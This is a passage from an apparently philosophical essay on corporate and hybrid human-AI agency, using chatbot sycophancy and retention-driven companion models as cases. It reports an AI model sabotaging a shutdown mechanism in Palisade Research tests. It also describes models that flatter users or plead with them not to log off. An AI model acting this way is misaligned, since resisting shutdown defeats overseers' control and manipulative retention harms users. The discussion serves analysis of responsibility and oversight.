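| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views conflict even though each reviewer's own views are consistent. Two of the three reviewers think that users like the version, two think that it is safe, and two think that the company shouldn't launch it. A committee that adopted all three majority views would accept that the version meets both conditions for launching but refuse to launch it.

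Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he developed it from a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts, and argued that any group that avows purposes will face it. It won't arise at every meeting. If each reviewer were equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views, the conflict would occur in 6 of 64 possible cases, or about 9%. That figure would approach 25% as the committee grew.

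The company has to choose a procedure, and the choice determines whether it launches the version. Under the premise-based procedure, it takes the votes on liking and safety as final and derives the decision from them, so it launches. If it instead counts only the votes on launching, it doesn't launch.

This conclusion-based procedure leaves the company without a settled reason for holding the version back. Moen counts that as a serious defect in a would-be agent, and it would matter when the company planned its next version. The engineers would work on safety if the committee had recorded that the model was unsafe, but would try to make the model more pleasing if the committee had recorded that users didn't like it.

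Pettit prefers procedures that let members notice and repair a conflict. In his straw-vote procedure, the committee votes on one question at a time and checks each result against the earlier ones. When the vote against launching conflicts with the votes on liking and safety, the members discuss which of the three to withdraw. They might then launch the version, or hold it back because they now agree that it is unsafe. If nobody gives way, the committee has failed as an agent, at least on this question.

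The same opinions from three reviewers can lead a company to launch or not launch, depending on the procedure that combines them. Someone who knows that most of the reviewers oppose launching still can't tell what the company will do. In 2002, List and Pettit proved more generally that, under certain further conditions, a procedure can't guarantee consistent group views if it settles each question using only the members' views on that question. A group's attitudes may still depend entirely on its members' attitudes, but to work out the group's view on one question, we may also need to know the members' views on related questions and the procedure that combines them.

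The gap between a company and its staff can widen when different departments answer different questions. Suppose a company launches a version if the data team decides that users like it and the safety team decides that it is safe. Everyone on the data team thinks that users like the version but that it is unsafe, while everyone on the safety team thinks that it is safe but that users don't like it. Each team approves the version on its own question, so the company launches a version that everyone involved thinks it should hold back. Moen discusses a logical example with this structure and calls it a very special case. It may be less special in companies that divide launch approval among specialists, though it still requires each team to disagree with the other's finding.

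The dilemma refutes only the summative account, which equates a company's beliefs with those of most of its members. It doesn't show that a company has a mind over and above its people and rules, because an observer who knew every reviewer's opinions and the committee's procedure could predict each of these outcomes.

### What plays the part of belief and desire

Test results and dashboard figures are a product organization's most obvious representations of how things are. They count as the company's beliefs only if people use them to decide what to do. They must also change when users change, or the company will be acting on figures that nothing keeps accurate.

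On this account, employees can know something that their company doesn't believe. If the Model Behavior team did warn before the April 2025 release that HH was too sycophantic, we could say that members of the team believed this but OpenAI did not, because its launch process had no fixed role for such a judgment. Or we could say that OpenAI believed it, since its managers had heard the warning, but cared more about return rates. We would expect a sycophancy score in the launch report to have changed the decision only if the first description is correct.

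A company's motivations are easiest to find in its targets, bonuses and promotion criteria. A mission statement counts too if it affects what the company releases. Suppose a company says that it puts users' well-being first but pays its managers according to the share of users who return each week. It may have both goals, just as people often have conflicting goals, and its choices when the two conflict will show how much each one counts. A company can also have a goal that it has never declared. Pettit allows that a group acts on many attitudes that its authorized voice never spelled out, and that we ascribe these to make sense of its behavior, as we do with individuals.

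The product organization's main actions are releasing or withdrawing a version, changing a price and sending a reminder. A wide range of actions is important for purposive flexibility. If people began to leave Ash because a competitor was cheaper, Slingshot's loop could only keep comparing prompts, while the company could cut its price. In this respect the loop is closer to Pettit's sunflower and the company to his robot.

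### The product team and the firm

A product team can meet List's conditions by itself. Suppose it has its own dashboard, a target for seven-day retention and the authority to release features. It discovers that a weekly message from the chatbot brings people back and starts sending one to everybody. When users begin to ignore the messages, the team tries something else. The company's executives could overrule the team, but it would still be an agent, just as an employee with a boss is.

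The firm can be an agent at the same time as the team, with different beliefs and goals. For example, its finance department might find that the weekly messages remind subscribers to cancel, which the team's dashboard doesn't show, and the firm might then order the team to stop sending them. To explain that order, we need to attribute to the firm a desire for revenue and a belief about cancellations, neither of which the team had. Pettit notes that corporations usually act through subgroups, and the three conditions allow one agent to contain another.

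If the team had no power to act, only the firm would qualify as an agent. A group of analysts who run tests and pass the results to executives has representations and may have a preference about what happens next, but it doesn't make the decision. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team was in roughly this position because it could object to the release of HH but not block it.

Internal disagreement with management doesn't show that OpenAI was not an agent, since List accepts that members may fight over a group's direction for years. He would ask whether we still need to ascribe goals to the whole group to explain what it does. The public evidence about OpenAI concerns one release and its withdrawal, which is too little to establish that we need to. But the company plainly has the ingredients of agency, because it measures its users' behavior, has ways of judging success, and can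 act on both. Whether the model belongs to this group is a separate question, because Pettit defines group agency as something that human beings exercise together.

### Whether corporate acts begin with individuals

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that a corporation's acts originate in its members, never in the corporation itself. In Fourie's summary, the corporation carries out its members' intentions while also shaping them. A chatbot company, for example, can't release a version unless someone approves it and someone deploys it. In 2003 Velasquez added that only individuals have intentions in the full sense, because only they have conscious minds. He allowed that we may speak as if a corporation had intentions, either by analogy or because the law requires us to treat it that way.

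Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, illustrate a company's dependence on its members by contrasting it with a computer program. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages, and the software goes on discriminating after he gives up his racist beliefs. But if all the members of a racist group gave up their beliefs, the group would change too, because they would start to remove its racist policies. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company would stop pursuing user retention if everyone in it stopped wanting it.

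List agrees that a group can't act unless some of its members do, but he denies that contributing to an act makes a person the agent who performed it. When the data and safety teams in the earlier example each certify one point, nobody on either team intends the company to launch. A description of their intentions would leave out the rule by which their two certifications led to the launch.

Velasquez could reply that somebody wrote that rule and somebody else keeps it in force. List does hold such people responsible, whether they knowingly carry out a group's act, authorize it or design the organization. At a chatbot company, these might be the manager who approves a release, the board, and whoever wrote the launch criteria. But he argues that their shares of responsibility may add up to less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*,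 a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

Bhargava and Velasquez object that a bad outcome doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear. That seems right, and List himself warns against concluding that something is responsible merely because blaming it would fill a gap. The ferry case therefore does little to show that companies are agents. The divided launch approval is better evidence because it concerns how the decision was made, regardless of who is to blame.

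The comparison with the mortgage software is more persuasive over years than over weeks. Pettit concedes that members remain ultimately in charge of their group. But if employees stopped caring about retention, the company would keep releasing whatever brought users back until its launch criteria, bonus plan and training rewards changed. To change them, employees would have to find where each one rewards retention and agree on what should replace it.

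List's conditions concern what a state does, not whether it is conscious. A test result can guide a company's releases whether or not anything in the company consciously believes it. Anyone who thinks real intentions require consciousness will reject these conditions for both companies and unconscious machines, but this disagreement doesn't change what we can expect a company to release.

### Agents as useful fictions

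Many people who talk about what a company wants would say, if pressed, that they don't mean it literally. Pettit's *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014) rejects three ways of treating group agents as fictions.

List disputes the view that ascribing agency to groups is only a metaphor. He points out that economists explain the behavior of firms with the same models of rational choice that they apply to individuals, and that scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has the property. We believe in gravity on the same grounds. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, because we can explain their behavior one person at a time. It is weakest in assuming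 that we can't explain a firm's behavior without ascribing agency to the firm, since the objectors to Tollefsen claim to explain it by describing the firm's members.

Others think that a group's apparent agency belongs to particular people behind it. This is true of a company that does whatever its founder says, but it is harder to defend for the launch committee. Under the premise-based procedure, the company does what Reviewer 1 wanted, but that reviewer has no more authority than the others and will lose on other occasions. When the data and safety teams' decisions together lead to a launch, nobody wanted that result.

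The remaining group holds that our theories of the social world can do without group agents. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agents are fictions, challenging List and Pettit's realism. Strategic voting, as in Moen's political party example, is a reason to side with the skeptics. Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure and Reviewer 2, who thinks the version is unsafe, expects to lose the vote on safety. She can still stop the launch by voting that users don't like the version, though she knows they do. Reviewer 3 sincerely votes the same way, so the motion fails. The company now officially holds that users dislike a version they like, and an observer has to look at the individual reviewers to see why.

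List and Pettit recognize the problem and propose encouraging members to care more about answering each question correctly than about the final decision. They admit this is hard to achieve, and Moen concludes that groups are agents only under ideal conditions.

The false belief could still affect what the company does. If the committee records that users didn't like the version, the people who build the next one may make it more agreeable, which Reviewer 2 probably didn't want. An observer who knew only the reviewers' real opinions would have expected work on safety. Moen's argument therefore shows that a company's beliefs can have causes that we see only by studying its members, but those beliefs may still explain what the company does afterward. Strategic voting would weaken the realist's case more if it were so common that the company's recorded beliefs had no stable connection with its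 later decisions.

### Social and electronic hardware

List sees group agents and AI systems as examples of the same phenomenon. According to functionalism, a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Agency could then run on biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots and other AI systems, or social hardware in organizations. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system whose hardware consists of people. The launch committee's procedure would then be a short program that three reviewers carry out. Like an AI system, the committee combines inputs from several sources and needs to keep its conclusions consistent.

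List also acknowledges that people make up a group agent, so its attitudes depend on theirs, whereas people usually only design and operate an AI system. Bhargava and Velasquez reject the comparison because of this difference. They argue that an AI system isn't composed of agents and doesn't have to act through them, and they conclude that theories of corporate responsibility can't be used to determine whether it is responsible for anything. Their conclusion is about moral responsibility, so it doesn't affect List's more modest claim that both kinds of system can have beliefs and goals and act on them.

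List returned to the parallel in 2025 and argued that corporations and AI systems might even have free will, in the undemanding sense of choosing between options and controlling what they do. But he thought that treating a chess computer as an agent that makes choices would over-interpret it, because a mechanical description of how it selects the highest-scoring move works just as well and is simpler. The same would apply to many automatic launch rules. A firm that rewrites its launch rules when they stop serving its goals is a better candidate for agency.

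Fourie's 2026 restatement adopts List's idea that agency can have different kinds of hardware, and separates legal agency from moral agency. In that classification, a corporation is a conventional example of a legal agent because it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Whether it is also a moral agent is contested. Treating an individual AI system as either kind of agent is controversial.

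The parallel implies that a chatbot company and its model could each be an agent, but it doesn't follow that they form a third agent together. A firm might release a model because the model retains users, while the model flatters them only because flattery earned high scores in training. To meet List's conditions, the combination would need beliefs and goals that guide what it does as a whole, and the firm's own beliefs and goals may be enough to explain that behavior.

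## Whether the model is a part of the firm, a tool or something separate

Even if a chatbot company is an agent, its model could relate to it in several ways. The model could be a tool, like a newspaper's printing press. It could be a part of the company that does some of the company's noticing, deciding or acting, like a staff reporter. Or it could be a separate agent that has its own goal but works for the company, like a freelancer.

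Different observations would favor each relation. A tool has only the purposes its users give it, so if the model is a tool, it should serve a new purpose as readily as the old one once staff have set it up to do so. If the model is part of the company, the company's conduct should depend on what the model detects or decides, even when no person reviews the matter. If the model is a separate agent, it should keep the old goal after the company changes its goal, and look for new ways to pursue the old one.

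These categories can overlap. A human employee is part of a company and also has her own goals, so evidence that a model has its own goal wouldn't show that it is outside the company.

### Planning software and rain sensors

Most theories of group agency assume that a group's attitudes come from the people in it. *Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, 2020) rejects this assumption. Suppose Starbucks believes the time is right to expand into Namibia, simply because the head of the regional division believes it. The company then buys planning software and adopts a policy of doing whatever the software recommends. If the software recommends expanding into Namibia, Starbucks still has the belief, but now because of the software. The paper calls this hybrid collective intentionality, meaning that nonhuman parts help produce a group's attitudes and actions.

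Such a part doesn't have to be an agent. If Uber installed sensors that pinged when it rained, so that it could raise prices, the sensors would gather evidence for Uber without believing or wanting anything. Brouwer and colleagues think that if nobody noticed a ping, Uber would have failed to act on evidence it had. But much of what employees believe isn't part of the company's evidence. A man who buys aircraft for an airline may have opinions about breakfast cereal, but the airline has no mechanism for those opinions to affect its actions.

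By this standard, the software that counts returning users is part of a chatbot company. The model seems to be part of it too, since it writes the replies that the company sells. But Brouwer and colleagues count a component's act as the company's only if the component acts on the company's behalf. A model does so when it answers a question, but the case is harder when it begs a user not to log off. If the company trained it to prolong conversations, it begs on the company's behalf. If the company's rules forbid begging, the model is more like a bank teller who gives customers betting tips, which the teller does at work but not on behalf of the bank.

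In *Hybrid collective intentionality (extended abstract)*, Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello settle such cases by imagining an ideal interpreter who knows every physical fact about the company and looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behavior. Unlike the observers in Dennett's and Tollefsen's accounts, this interpreter doesn't need to exist. The interpreter also has to work out the company's structure, including how information moves through it and which parts act for it. Other things being equal, the interpreter should choose the structure that makes the company most rational. This rule tends to excuse companies for the conduct that people most want to blame them for, because a company looks more rational if its misbehaving model wasn't acting for it.

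Brouwer and colleagues reject the view that machines only extend the minds of the people who use them, as a metal detector extends a security guard's senses. They argue that some machines, such as a camera that recognizes a threat and raises the alarm itself, do a job that a person could have done. They see no reason to call the person a part of airport security but the camera an extension of somebody nearby. The view they reject is more convincing for a dashboard, which has no effect until someone reads it, than for a model that answers millions of people without anyone checking its replies first.

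### Three criteria, and a mind that spreads too far

A model could be part of a company that was already an agent without it. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, asks when people and an AI system make up a new agent together, and gives three criteria:

- Goal alignment: the parts share a set of goals that guides what they do.
- Functional complementarity: each part contributes something that the others can't. For example, an AI system finds patterns in a huge number of scans, and a doctor weighs them against what she knows about the patient.
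- Stable interactivity: the parts keep adjusting to each other, so that their cooperation survives errors and surprises. A radiologist learns when the system's confidence is misleading, and the system improves through her feedback.

A chatbot company and its model easily meet the second criterion, because the model can talk to all users at once, while the staff can see which users return and choose the next version. The staff and the model also interact stably, though slowly. The staff adjust the model in each round of training, and the model's replies change the figures that the staff study.

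Goal alignment is harder to satisfy. A model whose goal is thumbs-up ratings and a company whose goal is returning users don't share a goal, even if both goals lead to flattery. But the actor and the critic that Jørgensen and colleagues analyzed have different goals and still behave as one agent, so this criterion may be too strict. The article also requires the AI system to respect ethical norms and people's long-term interests. Taken strictly, this means that a company and a model that exploited lonely users together could never be one agent, however well they coordinated. A test for whether such an agent exists should require only that the parts' goals fit together, whether or not those goals are good.

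Critics of functional criteria warn of "cognitive bloat". If everything that contributes to a person's thinking is part of her mind, then a scholar who checks her facts on Google has a mind that includes Google's servers. The article accepts that this would be absurd, but distinguishes merely instrumental contributions, like a calculator's, from constitutive ones. A part belongs to the thinking system only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and the system can't do without it.

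This reply implies, though the article doesn't say so, that the same chatbot model could be a part of one company and a tool of another. A startup that rents the model and could change suppliers in an afternoon is using a tool. The model's developer may have built its tests, training data and staff routines around the model over several years, and would find it much harder to replace. The reply also leaves some cases doubtful, because companies depend on things to different degrees. It excludes the electricity supply, which processes no information, but perhaps not a search engine that every engineer in the company uses all day.

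### The left-handed staff

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that in many mixed groups the people won't form an agent by themselves. A company's left-handed employees aren't an agent, because they have no goals as a group and coordinate only as part of the whole staff. If AI systems took over the jobs of all the right-handed employees, it is hard to see how that would make the left-handed ones an agent. The mixed group might be the only group agent there, in which case we couldn't take the simpler approach of leaving the model out and treating the company's people as the agent.

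Storrs-Fox's argument depends on how the people coordinate. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers, testers and engineers debated a release and then decided on it, so they were a working group with or without GPT-4o. Slingshot had automated more of the work, but its staff had still set up the procedure. The argument would fit a company that had handed its planning, testing and launch approval to AI systems and kept only a few people in the legal and finance departments.

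Storrs-Fox is mainly interested in blame. Most people don't think a dog is morally guilty when it dirties a carpet, because dogs can't understand moral matters, and many philosophers say the same about today's AI systems. A mixed group can understand moral matters through its human members. But Storrs-Fox thinks the group is culpable for an action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right positions. He has not settled every detail of this view. The Institute for Ethics in AI's agenda for a July 2025 workshop in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists his opening talk on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy at all.

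If he is right, a chatbot company is more clearly culpable for releasing a flattering model than for any single flattering reply. People at the company considered the release and could have stopped it, but nobody there reads a reply before the user does. The company could still be culpable for the replies as a group if its testers had seen enough replies to know what the model would produce.

### Users, advertisers, investors and rivals

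If the system's boundary includes the model, it might also have to include users, who rate answers; advertisers and investors, who supply money; and rivals, who give the company a reason to hurry.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a way to study such a system without first deciding which part of it is the agent. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of outcomes from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One example is a sealed chamber containing builders, bricks, food and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house that matches the blueprint. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

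By this definition, a chatbot company and its users are an optimizing system for retention if the return rate recovers after a disturbance, such as a long outage or an unpopular new version. The users belong to this system, as the bricks belong to the house-building system, because the outcome consists partly in what happens to them. This doesn't make them part of an agent, since an optimizing system need not be one. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

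Flint also asks how clearly a system divides into something that does the optimizing and something that undergoes it. When a robot moves a vase, the robot and the vase are clearly separate, but a tree can't be divided this way. A chatbot company is somewhere in between, because the staff and the model act on users' habits, but users' ratings also help train the next model, so the users do some of the optimizing without meaning to.

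An optimizing system can need a part that isn't the one doing the optimizing. A person trying to get rich needs a working liver, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer for wealth. The same may be true of a model. The company could clearly be steering toward retention, and need the model to do it, even if there is no answer to whether the model is the part that steers.

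For everyone else around the company, Brouwer and colleagues' condition is more useful, because it depends on whether they act on the company's behalf. Users who press thumbs-up act for themselves. So do advertisers, even if they influence the company's goals by paying more for a larger daily audience. Brouwer and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Brian Epstein in which an outsider helps to determine what a group decides. The board of Boston's transit authority can set fares only after an official who isn't a board member has called the meeting to order.

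Investors are part of the company for some purposes but not others. When they vote at a shareholders' meeting, they help make the company's decision, but when they sell their shares, they act for themselves. An outside law firm may act for the company more fully than the company's owners do. Brouwer and colleagues point out that if a company hires lawyers to respond to a dispute, the lawyers' position is the company's position, even if nobody at the company understands it.

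Rivals never act on the company's behalf, so they are part of its surroundings. But if one company stopped flattering its users and many of them moved to a rival that flattered them more, total flattery would hardly change. A regulator who wanted to reduce it would have to treat the whole market as one system, without needing to assume that the market had a mind.

### Relative to a frame

So far the boundary has moved with the question. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from a standard definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach it. To check any of these, they say, an observer must first make a choice that the system doesn't dictate:

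- The boundary can go in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- The source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues conceded about their own causal diagrams.
- A goal is always available, even for a rock, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
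- Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

Together these choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

Two analysts can reasonably identify different agents in the same chatbot company. One draws the boundary around the model, counts every change in its replies as adaptation, and finds an agent that adjusts to each user within a conversation. The other draws the boundary around the whole company and counts only changes in what it releases, so the agent is a company that adapts every few months and uses the model to talk to users.

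McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a result that makes goals look easy to attribute. They describe a system only by its outward behavior, the probability of each output given all previous inputs and outputs. They then pair the system with an environment and a condition for success. A system behaves as if it were perfectly rational if no other behavior would give it a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The result is that a system is deterministic if and only if its behavior is the only best one for some pair of environment and success condition. In general, there are many such pairs.

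Suppose a company makes two launches and always releases the version whose name comes first alphabetically. Define success so that each launch that follows this rule has a 10% chance of succeeding and any other launch has none. If the goal is at least one success, following the rule twice achieves it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, while breaking the rule once lowers the probability to 0.10. The company is therefore rational, given a goal made to fit its behavior. McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether their behavior is optimal for some goal. Methods like that of Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem only because researchers choose beforehand which goals and fixed rules to consider.

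Some frames for a chatbot company are better than others, although Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They themselves mention Dennett's principle of picking the frame that predicts or explains best. A purpose narrows the choice further. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform. Both descriptions are correct, but she needs the second to judge whether it is safe to step off. An engineer who has to stop a model's flattery by Friday needs a frame that separates the model from the rest of the company, while a board that wants to keep flattery out of the next five versions needs one that includes the training rewards and the launch criteria. Either can find out if they chose badly, because the flattery will continue or come back.

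McGregor and colleagues' result covers how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but not what the system is made of. Someone who can change one part of a company and watch whether the others follow has evidence that the company's outward behavior alone doesn't supply.

### The company drops its target and the model doesn't

A hypothetical company runs a companion chatbot. For two years it has trained the model to get users to send one more message and has released whichever version had the highest return rate. The model has learned to answer "good night" with a reason to stay. Then a new chief executive removes return rates from the launch criteria and from everyone's bonuses, and tells the staff that users should feel free to leave. Nobody retrains the model, so it keeps telling users how lonely it will be without them.

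If the model is a tool, someone has configured it wrongly. The staff should change its system prompt or retrain it, and the blame falls on whoever configured it and whoever left it running.

If the model is part of the company, the company has only partly changed its goal, like a firm with a branch office that never received the new handbook. Fixing this one model won't be enough, because the old target may also remain in the reward used for training, in a predictor fitted to old conversations, or in the examples staff will use for the next version. The company as a whole is to blame for the farewells, including those after the announcement.

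If the model is a separate agent, it has a goal that the company no longer shares. The staff would then have to change the goal itself and check that the old one was gone, not just hidden. In the meantime, they should limit what the model can do, for example by blocking it from sending notifications. The model might be to blame, if it can be blamed at all, and the company would be to blame for poor supervision.

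The view that the company and the model are one composite agent fits this case poorly. The goal of retention predicted both the launches and the farewells before the change, but now it predicts only the farewells. Jørgensen and colleagues' standard requires a one-agent model to stay correct after a change like this, and this one doesn't. The view would fit again if the announcement turned out to be empty. If managers learned about the farewells and left them alone because subscriptions were holding up, the company would have changed its criteria but kept its goal.

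| If the model is | What to repair | Whom to blame | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Its system prompt or weights | The people who set it up or left it running | A new setting ends the behavior, and nothing replaces it |
| A part of the company | Every place where the old target survives | The company | New versions do the same until the training changes |
| A separate agent | Its goal, and what it has permission to do | The model, if it can be blamed, and the company for its supervision | It replaces forbidden tactics with others |
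| A part of one composite agent | The goal of the whole | The whole | Launches and replies change together |

The easiest test is to forbid the model from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, and see what it does instead. Suppose the model used to answer 40 of every 100 goodbyes with a plea and 5 with a sudden question about the user's problems. The staff then forbid pleas in the system prompt. If pleas fall to 2 and questions stay at 5, the model is behaving like a tool. If pleas fall to 2 and questions rise to 43, it has found another way to keep people talking, and the staff should take seriously the possibility that it has a goal of its own. If pleas stay at 40, the staff learn little, since a strong habit and a persistent goal would both produce that result.

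Flint calls an optimizing system retargetable if a tiny change in the right place makes it pursue a different outcome. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another spot, but redirecting a tree's growth would mean changing the genes in every cell. At the companion company, the new chief executive replaced one number in the launch criteria, which redirected the launches but not the replies. The company therefore stored its target in at least two places.

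### Choosing whom to hold liable

A court that hears a complaint about the farewells has to pick a defendant. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law may need to establish. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can give those agents an incentive to behave well.

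Thin identity is easy to establish for the companion company, because it runs the model under its own name. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity won't be enough as AI agents become more independent. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it, whereas Wal-Mart can't watch all its employees all the time.

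They also answer the objection that AI systems are mere tools. They point out that an AI agent organizing a poetry reading chooses the venue, guests and date itself, and that ChatGPT became sycophantic although nobody asked it to. Neither example shows that a model has a separate goal. A caterer who picks the menu is still working toward the client's party. A badly adjusted machine also does things nobody asked for, so the sycophancy is as good an example of a faulty tool as of an agent with its own aims.

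An AI model differs most from an employee in how it got its goals. Wal-Mart hires adults whose characters other people shaped, but a chatbot company chooses the rewards that shape its model. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if it had all the capacities of a moral agent. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a similar conclusion using List and Pettit's test, which holds an agent responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two conditions but questions whether it has enough control over many kinds of harm. She would treat AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settle what to build. On her view, the companion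 company should first fix how it decides what to reward. List is more willing to accept that AI systems could themselves be responsible under certain conditions.

Arbel and colleagues can set much of this aside because they want to deter AI agents, whether or not those agents deserve blame. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show that deterrence requires the unit the law punishes to match how goals are divided up. If Anna is punished whenever Betty does something wrong, Betty won't be deterred unless she cares about Anna. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

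A chatbot's goal could belong to the weights, to one running copy or to a single conversation, and it isn't obvious which. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that some models take other copies into account. The companion company could run a similar test by telling the model that a departing user is about to open a new conversation with another copy. Pleading with the user to stay would then serve the goal of prolonging only the current conversation, but not the goal of getting the user to return.

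For now, the company is the better target for penalties, even if the model is a separate agent. A fine wouldn't deter the model, but the company controls the weights, so a large enough fine would make it worthwhile for the company to retrain the model. This stops working if the company can't detect the behavior being penalized, or if other people run copies that it doesn't control.

Arbel and colleagues designed a legal form for that situation, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary corporation, it would be a legal person, but each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, so that an injured person could trace the act to the A-corp and its owners. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems running an A-corp would try to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps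 that did this badly would run out of resources, and those that survived would be coherent agents that respond to fines.

This would deter a model that plans ahead, but one that pleads with users out of habit would go on pleading while its A-corp went bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues could answer that bankruptcy would then remove such a model, but that would happen only if the fines exceeded the revenue from users who stayed because of the pleading. In the companion business, the revenue may be larger, and selection would then favor the A-corps that plead.

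Others worry more about companies blaming their software to avoid responsibility. An article on AIhub argues that calling a system a moral agent when it merely works by itself lets people deflect responsibility, at a time when the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. A-corps partly address this concern because their human owners would be on record, though the owners would pay only for harms they could reasonably have prevented.

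Whichever unit becomes standard may be hard to change. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the conventions in today's agent software will determine where authority, auditing and responsibility lie, and that adding these later is far harder than designing them in. For example, if the companion company's logs record only which version of the model wrote a plea, a court can't trace the plea beyond the model. Logs that also record which reward trained that version and who approved its release would let the court decide whether to hold the engineers, the managers or the company responsible.

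## Do companies keep pursuing retention when one route is closed?

If a company wants users to keep coming back and can no longer achieve this by flattering them, we would expect it to try another method. Scandals, lawsuits and companies' own safety rules have ruled out some methods of retaining users, so product histories can serve as rough tests of this prediction.

The experiments are rough because a large software company launches new features all the time. One of them will probably raise retention soon after any setback, whatever the company wants, and an observer looking for a substitute will find it. A substitute is better evidence if the company started work on it after losing the old route, and if the company gave up something else to build it. Users can also switch activities on their own. If a rule limits scrolling and teenagers send more messages instead, total use may hold steady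 without any action by the company.

A company that closes one route to retention and leaves it closed may still have retention as a goal, just as a commuter who stops cutting through a neighbor's garden still wants to get home. If the company accepted a lasting fall in return visits and didn't try to make up for it, that would be evidence against the goal.

### OpenAI after the rollback

OpenAI closed one route itself when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the March version it restored was also sycophantic. The Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI went no further back because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding. The company therefore gave up any extra return visits the April update had brought, but its chatbot still flattered users.

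In its August post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that a short visit often meant the product had worked. It also began reminding people to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracked retention, checking whether people came back each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

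The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to compare it with GPT-4o, and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company had never faced so much competitive pressure and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to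 have erotic conversations with it.

This is the closest thing in OpenAI's record to a second route. The company had made its default model less warm, saw that users were unhappy, and offered warmth to those who asked for it. But Google's rival chatbot Gemini had also grown from 450 million monthly users in July to a reported 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*, so Turley might have raised the alarm that month even if GPT-5 had been as flattering as its predecessor. A target for daily users is also not quite the same as a target for retention, because a company can meet the first by recruiting new users while nobody returns more often.

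Altman followed with a "code red" in December. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that his memo promised faster answers, better reliability, more personalization and a wider range of questions that ChatGPT could answer, none of which requires flattery. In an experiment at Chai Research, adding one second of delay to a chatbot's replies made conversations 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. A faster chatbot may therefore hold people longer without harming them. But a company that wanted only to be useful would also make its chatbot faster, so such an improvement is weak evidence of which goal the company has.

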